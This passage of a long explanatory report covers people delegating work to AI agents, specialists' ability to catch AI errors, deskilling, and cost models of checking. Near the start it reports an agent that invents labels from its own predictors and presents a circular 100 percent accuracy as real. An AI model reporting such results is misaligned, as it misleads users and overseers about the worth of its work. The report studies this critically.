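| Eve | 11 | 12 | stays | stays | left |
| Finn | 4 | 15 | stays | stays | stayed |

The model matches the label in all six cases, so the agent reports an accuracy of 100 percent. It matches what really happened in only three, which is no better than chance. Setting employees aside for a test is the usual way to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal the error here because the same rule produced the test labels.

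Let *x* be an employee's working pattern, *f* the made-up rule, *g* the trained model and *y* what the employee really did. The reported accuracy is the share of employees for whom *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). The company wants the share for whom *g*(*x*) = *y*, but the calculation doesn't use *y*. An imperfect score is no more reassuring. If the agent flips a random 10 percent of the labels to make them look more natural, a model that has recovered the rule exactly will score about 90 percent, and that figure measures only how much noise the agent added.

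Some repairs are only cosmetic. An agent might combine the two columns into a "risk score", base the label on it, and then drop the score from the predictors while keeping the columns it came from. Ma and colleagues' marking scheme gives no credit for this, but it does give credit for leaving out the columns that define the label, or for predicting a later period from an earlier one. These changes remove the circularity, but the label is still invented, so the model still doesn't predict resignations. Until someone supplies a record of who left, the notebook can only be a working prototype, and it should include a warning that the model's accuracy is meaningless.

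### Finished work that its owner cannot explain

Ma and colleagues scored each notebook for completeness (whether it contained the four things the brief asked for) and validity (the missing label, the circularity and the soundness of the test). They scored understanding separately, by what people could say about their own models, such as which columns went into them. Two of the researchers also rated how much of the decision-making in each session the person kept and how much went to the agent.

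Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less. Delegation had a correlation of 0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with poor understanding. Participants who began by pasting the whole brief into the agent handed in notebooks that were 82 percent complete on average, compared with 18 percent for those who explored the data and broke the task into parts. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. They hadn't realised that the data lacked a record of who left, although this was in the brief.

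The link with validity is much weaker. The participants who understood their work best averaged 62 percent on validity and the others 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. It is safer to say that understanding a notebook did not guarantee it was sound than to say, as Ma and colleagues do in their abstract, that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Five of the 20 participants trained no model and so could not have made one circular, and the researchers left the items on circularity out of those five participants' validity scores.

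Experience in data science helped, but not reliably. The eight participants who reported the most experience scored 51 percent on understanding, against 22 percent for the other twelve. Three of the eight scored zero. One of them, a senior data scientist, handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing their output. None of the 11 people with circular forecasts noticed the fault, including four from the more experienced group.

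Two participants tried to have AI do the checking. One asked the agent whether the prototype included all the requirements, and another had agents criticise each other's work. Both notebooks were 100 percent complete, but no one found the circularity in either. The question about requirements was reasonable, but the agent could answer it correctly without mentioning the fault, because the brief had no rule against deriving the label from the predictors.

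A later exercise without AI gives some idea of which errors people find. The researchers had planted errors in an analysis of who used an AI tool at work. Seventy percent of participants objected that it left out everyone who didn't use the tool, which anyone could see from the text. Nobody objected to a passage explaining what a negative correlation would mean, though the reported correlations were about −0.005, which is practically zero. The passage reads well by itself, so a reader has to compare it with the numbers to find the error.

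Participants' prior trust in AI had no clear relationship with the quality of their notebooks, but those who trusted AI more were markedly more confident in their output. If a manager asks a colleague whether they are happy with a forecast, the answer may therefore reflect the colleague's attitude to AI more than the quality of the forecast.

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a study of 20 people at one company. The half-hour limit also creates part of the trade-off, because anyone who stops to think will finish less. The company had given job applicants several days for the same task. The correlations also don't show that delegating caused the poor understanding, since people who knew less data science had more reason to delegate. But the experienced participants who understood little had also been very hands-off, which suggests that delegation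 itself accounts for some of the poor understanding.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

An earlier BCG experiment tested consultants in their own field, so it isn't direct evidence about outsiders, but it shows what happens when the AI is wrong and the person would probably have been right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 758 consultants who worked in 2023, either with the April version of GPT-4 or without AI. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks that tests had shown GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster, and scored about 5.8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier test gained the most.

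The other half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked sufficient on its own and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, given all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those given only GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received an introduction to prompting.

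If everyone who adopted GPT-4's answer was wrong, and everyone else did as well as the consultants without AI, then the share who adopted it, *r*, can be estimated from the scores. For the group without the introduction, 84.5 × (1 − *r*) = 70.6, so *r* is about 16 percent. For the group with the introduction, it is about 29 percent. By this rough estimate, most consultants did not adopt GPT-4's wrong answer. The introduction may have made people more likely to adopt it, though the difference between the two groups is borderline statistically significant.

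More worryingly, the wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 were more convincing than those written without it. Graders who didn't know the correct answer scored them roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. A chief executive who judged advice by how well someone had argued it would have been worse off with the advice written using GPT-4.

The researchers chose this single case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the 19-point drop (averaged over the two groups with AI) can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants. The "jagged frontier" of the title means that a model may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person. Even people who knew the work well couldn't reliably tell which tasks the model could do.

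### Crossing between two departments

The most encouraging evidence that AI can bridge fields comes from a trial at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes how professionals from research and development and from the commercial side worked on real product problems from their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs with one person from each side, and with or without AI. The published version covers 791 people. A post of the same name in co-author Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, dates the trial to the summer before the working paper, and The Change Lab's blog gives the model as GPT-4.

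Without AI, the researchers and developers leaned towards technical proposals and the commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI. Individuals with AI also produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs without it, so in this respect AI was a substitute for a colleague from the other department.

A balanced proposal can still be wrong. A commercial manager's idea may now include a sensible-sounding paragraph about chemistry, but someone has to test in the laboratory whether the chemistry works. The gains came mainly from better ideas, and there was little sign that AI made people better at selecting the best one. Like the outlines at IG, these were early proposals that other people would examine before anyone spent much money on them. The participants also knew the company's products and the problems of their own units,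 so they were more like IG's marketing specialists than its developers.

### Why the results differ

Both BCG experiments used tasks that GPT-4 got wrong when left to itself, yet the consultants gained up to 49 points in one and lost 19 in the other. Much of the difference lies in how well they would have done alone. Suppose that a person would score *h* without AI, that the AI's own output would score *a*, and that the person adopts the AI's output in a share *r* of cases without being able to tell good output from bad. The average result is

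*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*,

and the gain over working alone is *r* × (*a* − *h*). For a consultant who can't code, *h* is so low that even a flawed program earns more of the marks. For a consultant facing a familiar kind of business case, *h* was 84.5 percent and *a* was close to zero. So AI will tend to look most helpful exactly where people know least, without their having judged anything.

The formula leaves out the value a checker adds by adopting good outputs and rejecting bad ones. This is much easier for some tasks than others. Badly wrong code often stops with an error message, which a consultant with no training can paste back to try again. A circular forecast or a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand produces no error message.

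How the work was scored also matters. Wiles and colleagues gave credit for each correct step, while the brand case had one right answer. At IG and Procter & Gamble, people judged quality on a scale, and a proposal can score well that way despite a flaw that would later make it fail. Only Ma and colleagues asked participants in detail what they understood about their own product, and some with complete notebooks could explain almost nothing. The other experiments could have included many such people.

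Ma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI narrows the gap between more and less skilled people when time is short, but benefits the more skilled when it isn't. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Access to the model raised average performance, but here too the gains were far from equal.

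### What stronger models may fix

GPT-4 was an old model by late 2026, and newer models would probably avoid some of these failures. The coding task had a single correct answer and clear instructions for cleaning the data, which is the kind of work agents now do best. In the brand case, the decisive details were in the interview notes, so a stronger model would have a good chance of finding them. If Bojinov is right that outsiders perform at the model's baseline, their work should improve as that baseline rises. He and Candelon expect the wall at IG to move.

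A better agent might also avoid the circular forecast. According to the brief, the label was missing, so the agent could have raised the problem, and a better one might refuse to report an accuracy score. But a warning helps only if the user takes it in, and five of the twelve less experienced participants and three of the eight more experienced ones couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left. Someone would also still have to give the model the leaving dates.

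Better drafts also don't help if the user's edits make them worse. IG's technology specialists preferred clear, direct articles, and they would presumably have edited a better draft to suit that preference. Advising them to leave the draft alone would help only if the draft was right, and they couldn't tell whether it was.

When a model makes fewer errors, its users have fewer chances to learn caution. Suppose a user could recognise every error on sight. If the model is wrong one time in three, the chance of seeing no errors in ten outputs is below 2 percent, so the user soon learns to be careful. If it is wrong one time in fifty, the chance is 82 percent. The user of the more accurate model is better off and is right to trust it more, but will probably have seen no errors in ten outputs when deciding whether the next contract needs a lawyer.

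## How well specialists catch AI errors, and whether they keep the skill

Suppose the bicycle-shop owner does pay a lawyer who knows German sales law to read her translated contract. The lawyer can see that "warranty" may have lost a distinction the shop needs, but might miss it after reading thirty-nine AI translations with nothing wrong in them. Psychologists were writing about this problem decades before chatbots existed.

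The classic paper is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also lose the skills they will need when something goes wrong. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task" if the engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has little basis for overruling it.

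If she is right, specialists who check AI's work will miss errors they are able to recognise, and will get worse at recognising them as checking replaces doing the work themselves. The evidence for the first prediction is much better than for the second.

### What specialists notice and what they miss

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question an AI system about papers they had written. One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. An AI developer who read the answer noted that it lacked detail. The scientist saw that it got the chronology wrong and left out the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. Someone who didn't know the project probably couldn't have noticed these errors.

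Nobody is better placed to check an answer about a paper than its author, and yet authors missed things too. When ten other scientists did the same exercise, they readily found incorrect and incomplete answers but overlooked subtle fabrications and faulty citations, some of which they noticed once they had a list of 20 kinds of error to look for. (A second look might have helped even without the list.)

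Researchers often plant errors in AI output so that they know which outputs are wrong and can measure the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that checkers recognise as wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw scores and reasons from an AI judge built on Gemini 3 Flash, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had planted errors by changing 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They excluded eight of these errors as invalid and analysed the other 26. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

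The raters caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and only 55 percent of the four-point errors, even though a four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst. However, the researchers counted a neutral response as a miss.

These raters knew about teaching but not necessarily about the subject of each video. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Subject knowledge mattered less for the planted errors, because the researchers had excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video.

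The practical effect of these rates depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5 out of 100 outputs were wrong, the same raters would catch 2.2 of the 5 errors and miss 2.8, while objecting to 9.5 of the 95 correct outputs. Fewer than one in five of their objections would be right. Among the outputs they accepted, 3.2 percent would still be wrong, compared with 5 percent if nobody had checked.

### When errors are rare

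That calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes that people check just as well when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a security officer searches X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

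The volunteers gave up searching sooner, which is a reasonable response to finding nothing nearly every time and not quite the tiredness that Bainbridge described. A lawyer might similarly skim the fortieth translation because the first thirty-nine were fine, without feeling tired or careless. The size of the effect for contracts is a guess, since they give a reader more to think about than pictures of clutter do. But planted-error studies usually contain far more errors than ordinary work, so their detection rates may well be higher than those of a specialist who checks a good model's output every day.

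### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People subject to it may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Two radiology experiments compare how wrong advice affects people with different amounts of experience. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues (reviewed by Sánchez, 2026, in *Augmentation or erosion?*), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer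 Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 residents (doctors training as radiologists) received 15 written breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and decided on the next step, such as a biopsy.

| Readers | Task | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 81.3% | 24.8% |
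| Very experienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents | Choose the next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | Choose the next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, yet the table shows that wrong advice barely affected residents in their fourth or fifth year, while very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The residents read reports that described the findings in words, and the wrong risk estimates were off by a median of 41 percentage points, so the residents could see that the estimates contradicted the findings. The radiologists read mammograms, which leave more room for doubt about what they show. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when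 its output is harder to verify. If this is right, experience protects specialists to the extent that it gives them a firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

Neither experiment measured how often this happens in hospitals. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a real system would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The study of residents had only ten people at each level. GPT-4 Turbo generated its cases, and two radiologists decided the right answers. Wrong advice also did not cause all of the juniors' errors, since even with correct advice they put only 44 percent of the malignant cases in the right category.

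An AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead a specialist as much as a false warning can. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The readers were able to find many of these cancers, but when they used the AI, the lack of a prompt suggested that the image was clear.

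There are reasons not to conclude that specialists will simply follow whatever an AI system tells them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four of the others had used experts on tasks from their own work. A sense of responsibility may matter as well as knowledge, which could be why West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the general public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), at a rate of 3.9 percent compared with 9.0 percent. (Cadets also differ from the public in many other ways.)

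AI support can bring a large overall benefit even when it causes automation bias. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, described by Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. A hospital could reasonably accept that AI will cause its radiologists to miss some cancers if they find more in total.

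### Anchoring on an answer

Advice can also pull a specialist's judgement part of the way. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Researchers often measure the influence of advice by

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

Without AI advice, a pathologist might estimate that 30 percent of the cells in an image are cancerous, then settle on 40 percent after the AI estimates 50 percent. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

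Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own earlier figures did, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

A weight near 0.5 can be rational, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than trusting one, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But the same weight is harmful when the AI's advice is bad. If the true figure is 30 percent and the pathologist would have estimated it correctly, but the AI's estimate is 70 percent, a weight of 0.5 produces an estimate of 50 percent. The pathologist may still feel they have exercised independent judgement because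 they disagreed with the AI by 20 points.

In about 7 percent of assessments, an expert who had been right without advice was wrong after seeing incorrect advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. The 7 percent probably includes some ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes go from right to wrong without any advice.

Much of what people now check is prose rather than a number. A fluent draft might anchor its reader at least as strongly as a number does, because the reader has to imagine what a different draft would have said. Sánchez treats the effect of fluency as plausible but untested. The nearest evidence in the review is a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Half of them could consult a language model's suggestions, which had serious errors planted in three of six cases, and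 they reasoned less accurately than the others. Training evidently didn't make them immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to AI.

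### From doubt to action

Dong and colleagues provide only weak evidence that experts fail to act on AI errors they suspect. Their raters made their own ratings before seeing the AI's, then revised 21 percent of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where the AI was correct. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating, but someone who thinks the AI is wrong should usually leave their own rating alone.

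Early-stage radiology residents gave the AI's estimates a median confidence of 4 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong, so they apparently had some doubts about the wrong ones. They still chose the right next step in fewer than half of those cases. Mild doubt is easy to set aside when the AI gives a definite number and the doctor can't say what is wrong with it. The advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1 when the estimates were wrong, and they overruled the AI.

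Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University London, suggests that experts may also go along with AI because agreeing seems less risky than having to defend an override that turns out to be a mistake (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

Checkers also fail when they overrule a correct answer. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little, but the researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions. A detection rate therefore means little without a false alarm rate, since a checker who rejects everything will catch every error.

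### The colonoscopy studies

Deskilling means losing a skill. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

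Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

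With the AI switched on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent. This was about three points higher than the rate without AI in the second period, but lower than the same doctors' rate before they had the AI, so looking only at the second period would overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of these tools may have overstated it in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using AI on other days.

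The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could have reduced detection. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation. The fall in detection remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

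The fall also varied widely. It was 12.1 points at the clinic with the highest initial rate, where some decline was likely anyway if the first three months had been unusually good. It was 15.1 points among the five women and 2.9 among the 14 men, so a few individuals may account for most of the fall.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who object that the other outcomes didn't fall significantly, although they would be expected to if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is in line with the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, which the doctors found just as often as before.

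A prospective trial in Norway followed doctors for longer and grouped them by experience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 examinations. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

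| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect in Poland may have been temporary. Doctors who expect the AI to draw a box around anything suspicious might search less actively on days without it, then recover the habit once the tool is gone for good. That would also answer Osmani's other objection, that three months is too short for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill.

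This plausibly reconciles the studies, but the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. At the lower end, their detection rate would have dropped from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as much as in Poland. They also did not measurably improve with the AI, and may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their normal progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

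Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years and found no decline in detection rates when doctors worked without AI. Doctors with high initial rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors found large adenomas less often with the AI than without it, and invasive cancers less than half as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers tend to be hard to overlook, so it seems at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the study's matching didn't capture.

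On balance, the colonoscopy results fit a lapse in attention while doctors are using AI somewhat better than a lasting loss of skill. But one study had 19 doctors and another had 13, which is too few to rule out either explanation.

### What pilots lose

Airlines have relied on autopilots and computerised navigation for decades, so aviation has a longer record. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure. Margondai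 and colleagues regard this split between manual and cognitive skills as the best-established template for how automation affects experts' skills.

Casner's study is a useful template, but hand-flying skills can also decline. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Casner's study also tested its pilots only once, so it can't show how well they would have done the cognitive tasks earlier in their careers.

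The cognitive tasks are the most similar to checking AI. A pilot who notices that two instruments disagree and works out which has failed is doing much the same job as an analyst who wonders why a forecast of customer behaviour is 90 percent accurate. In Casner's study, pilots' performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. This suggests that staying engaged may preserve some of the skill, so people who check AI output attentively may keep more of it than those who have learned that the output is nearly always fine.

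### What Anthropic's engineers say

Software engineers were among the first to hand over much of their work to AI agents. In August 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its report, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade with heavy use of Claude. Some employees worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to tell whether Claude's code was safe to use. Some occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills.

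The engineers' concern is Bainbridge's argument again, and they had probably delegated more of their own work than almost anyone else at the time. But the study relied on what they reported about themselves and didn't test whether they had become worse at finding bugs. People often judge their own abilities poorly, as the photograph-labelling experiments showed, so the engineers might not have lost any skill, or might have lost more than they realise. Anthropic could find out by planting bugs in code that its engineers review without Claude's help, and repeating the test a year later.

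## When delegation saves time after checking is paid for

Whether a checker is worth paying depends on the price of the check, how often the AI is wrong and what a missed error costs. A checker who misses errors can still be worth paying, even though a very good one can cost more than the AI saves.

### The expected cost of a delegated task

Suppose someone gives a task to an AI system, checks the output once and repairs any error they find. The expected cost is

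*a* + *v* + *p*[*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*].

The cost of prompting, including the user's time, is *a*, and the cost of checking is *v*. The output is wrong with probability *p*. The checker catches a wrong output with probability *d* (the detection rate) and repairs it at cost *r*. A wrong output that the checker misses causes a loss *L*. Delegation saves money if the expected total of these costs is lower than the cost of having a person do the work.

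Suppose an experienced analyst would charge $400 to forecast which customers will cancel, and would make no mistakes. Prompting an agent costs $20, but its forecast is wrong 10 percent of the time, and acting on a wrong forecast wastes $5,000 in discounts. Either the analyst or a novice can check the agent's work. A novice who finds an error has to pay the analyst $400 to make the forecast from scratch.

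| Checker | *v* | *d* | *r* | Expected cost of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $100 | 0.8 | $100 | 20 + 100 + 0.10 × (80 + 1,000) = $228 |
| Novice | $60 | 0.2 | $400 | 20 + 60 + 0.10 × (80 + 4,000) = $488 |

Delegation saves $172 if the specialist checks the work and loses $88 if the novice does, even though the novice's check costs $40 less. The difference comes from missed errors, which cost an average of $100 per task with the specialist and $400 with the novice.

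The novice would break even at a cost of $3,900 per missed error, or at an agent error rate of about 7.8 percent. A better model can therefore make delegation worthwhile even if nobody gets better at checking. At an error rate of 5 percent, the novice's total would be $284.

Better models also weaken the case for checking. A check pays for itself only if *v* is less than *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*). At a 10 percent error rate, the novice's $60 check saves $92 on average. The novice's check costs more than it saves if the error rate is below about 6.5 percent, and the specialist's does if the rate is below about 2.6 percent. A firm that followed this arithmetic would stop checking once the error rate was low enough, and might not notice if the rate went back up, for example because staff had started giving the agent harder tasks. Some checking is probably worth paying for just to keep the estimate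 of *p* up to date.

The answer also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In the teaching-video experiment described earlier, raters caught 44 percent of the planted errors. If the experienced analyst did no better, delegation would cost $404, and it would be slightly cheaper for the analyst to make the forecast. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A novice who rejected 10 percent of the correct forecasts and paid $400 to replace each one would add $36 to the bill. But if the analyst's own forecasts were wrong 2 percent of the time, doing the work by hand would cost $500 including the cost of those errors, which is more than the agent and the novice together.

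*L* may be the hardest number to estimate, because it is the loss from errors the checker misses. If the obvious errors are mostly minor, such as a misspelt name in a contract, someone who estimates *L* from the errors they have caught will set it too low.

### The cost to verify and the measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They define the cost to verify a task as

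*w*(*S*) × *t* ÷ *S*,

where *S* is the checker's stock of experience, *w*(*S*) is the price of that person's time, and *t* is the feedback latency, meaning how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out. For a compiler error *t* is milliseconds, and for a venture-capital investment it is years. Experience makes checking faster but also more expensive per hour. If a checker with twice the experience earns half as much again, the cost falls by a quarter. If that person earns three times as much, the cost rises by half, and Catalini and colleagues warn of a "verification cost disease".

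A lawyer can read the bicycle-shop owner's contract in an hour, but the frames might not crack for five years. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost of checking because someone is liable for an undetected error the whole time. They divide by *S* because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. Their cost to verify therefore combines the cost of the check with some of the exposure to a missed error, which are separate in the formula above.

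They then apply two cost tests to every task. A task is cheap to automate if an agent can do it for less than the human wage. It is affordable to verify if checking it costs less than a budget *B*, the most anyone would pay for the check. The two tests sort tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
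| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose that out of ten tasks, agents can cheaply do six and people can afford to check six, but only three tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet agents can cheaply do three tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the size of the runaway risk zone matters more than the gap. The two measures are equal once agents can do every task cheaply.

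Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap is structurally widening, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. In their core model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by a quantity that grows with computing power, so it falls towards zero, while the cost to check the work doesn't depend on computing power. The model holds wages and budgets fixed, and experience may even shrink, because they expect AI to take over the junior work that builds it. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes checking time as "fixed by biology". The model doesn't go that far, since checking gets cheaper with more experience or faster feedback, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both. The model can't settle how fast AI tools will lower the cost of checking, which is an empirical question.

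A more basic problem is that the model has no detection rate. In the model, a task is either affordable to verify or not, and inexperience only raises the cost. In practice, an inexperienced checker often finishes quickly and misses errors, like the novice whose check cost $60. A manager who looked only at the cost of checking would put that task in the safe zone.

### When the worker decides how much to check

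Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work with nearly the same ingredients as the cost formula, but they let the worker choose how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after catching one. The redone work can also be wrong. If the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the worker succeeds alone with probability *h*, and the worker catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, then a delegated task succeeds with probability

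*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *h*.

In one illustration, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. At those rates, delegating beats working alone only if the worker catches more than about 38 percent of the AI's errors.

Workers in the model either work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. For a given amount of checking, a worker's gain is proportional to the share of work delegated, so if delegating some of the work is beneficial, delegating all of it is best. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make a worker switch from doing all of the work by hand to delegating all of it.

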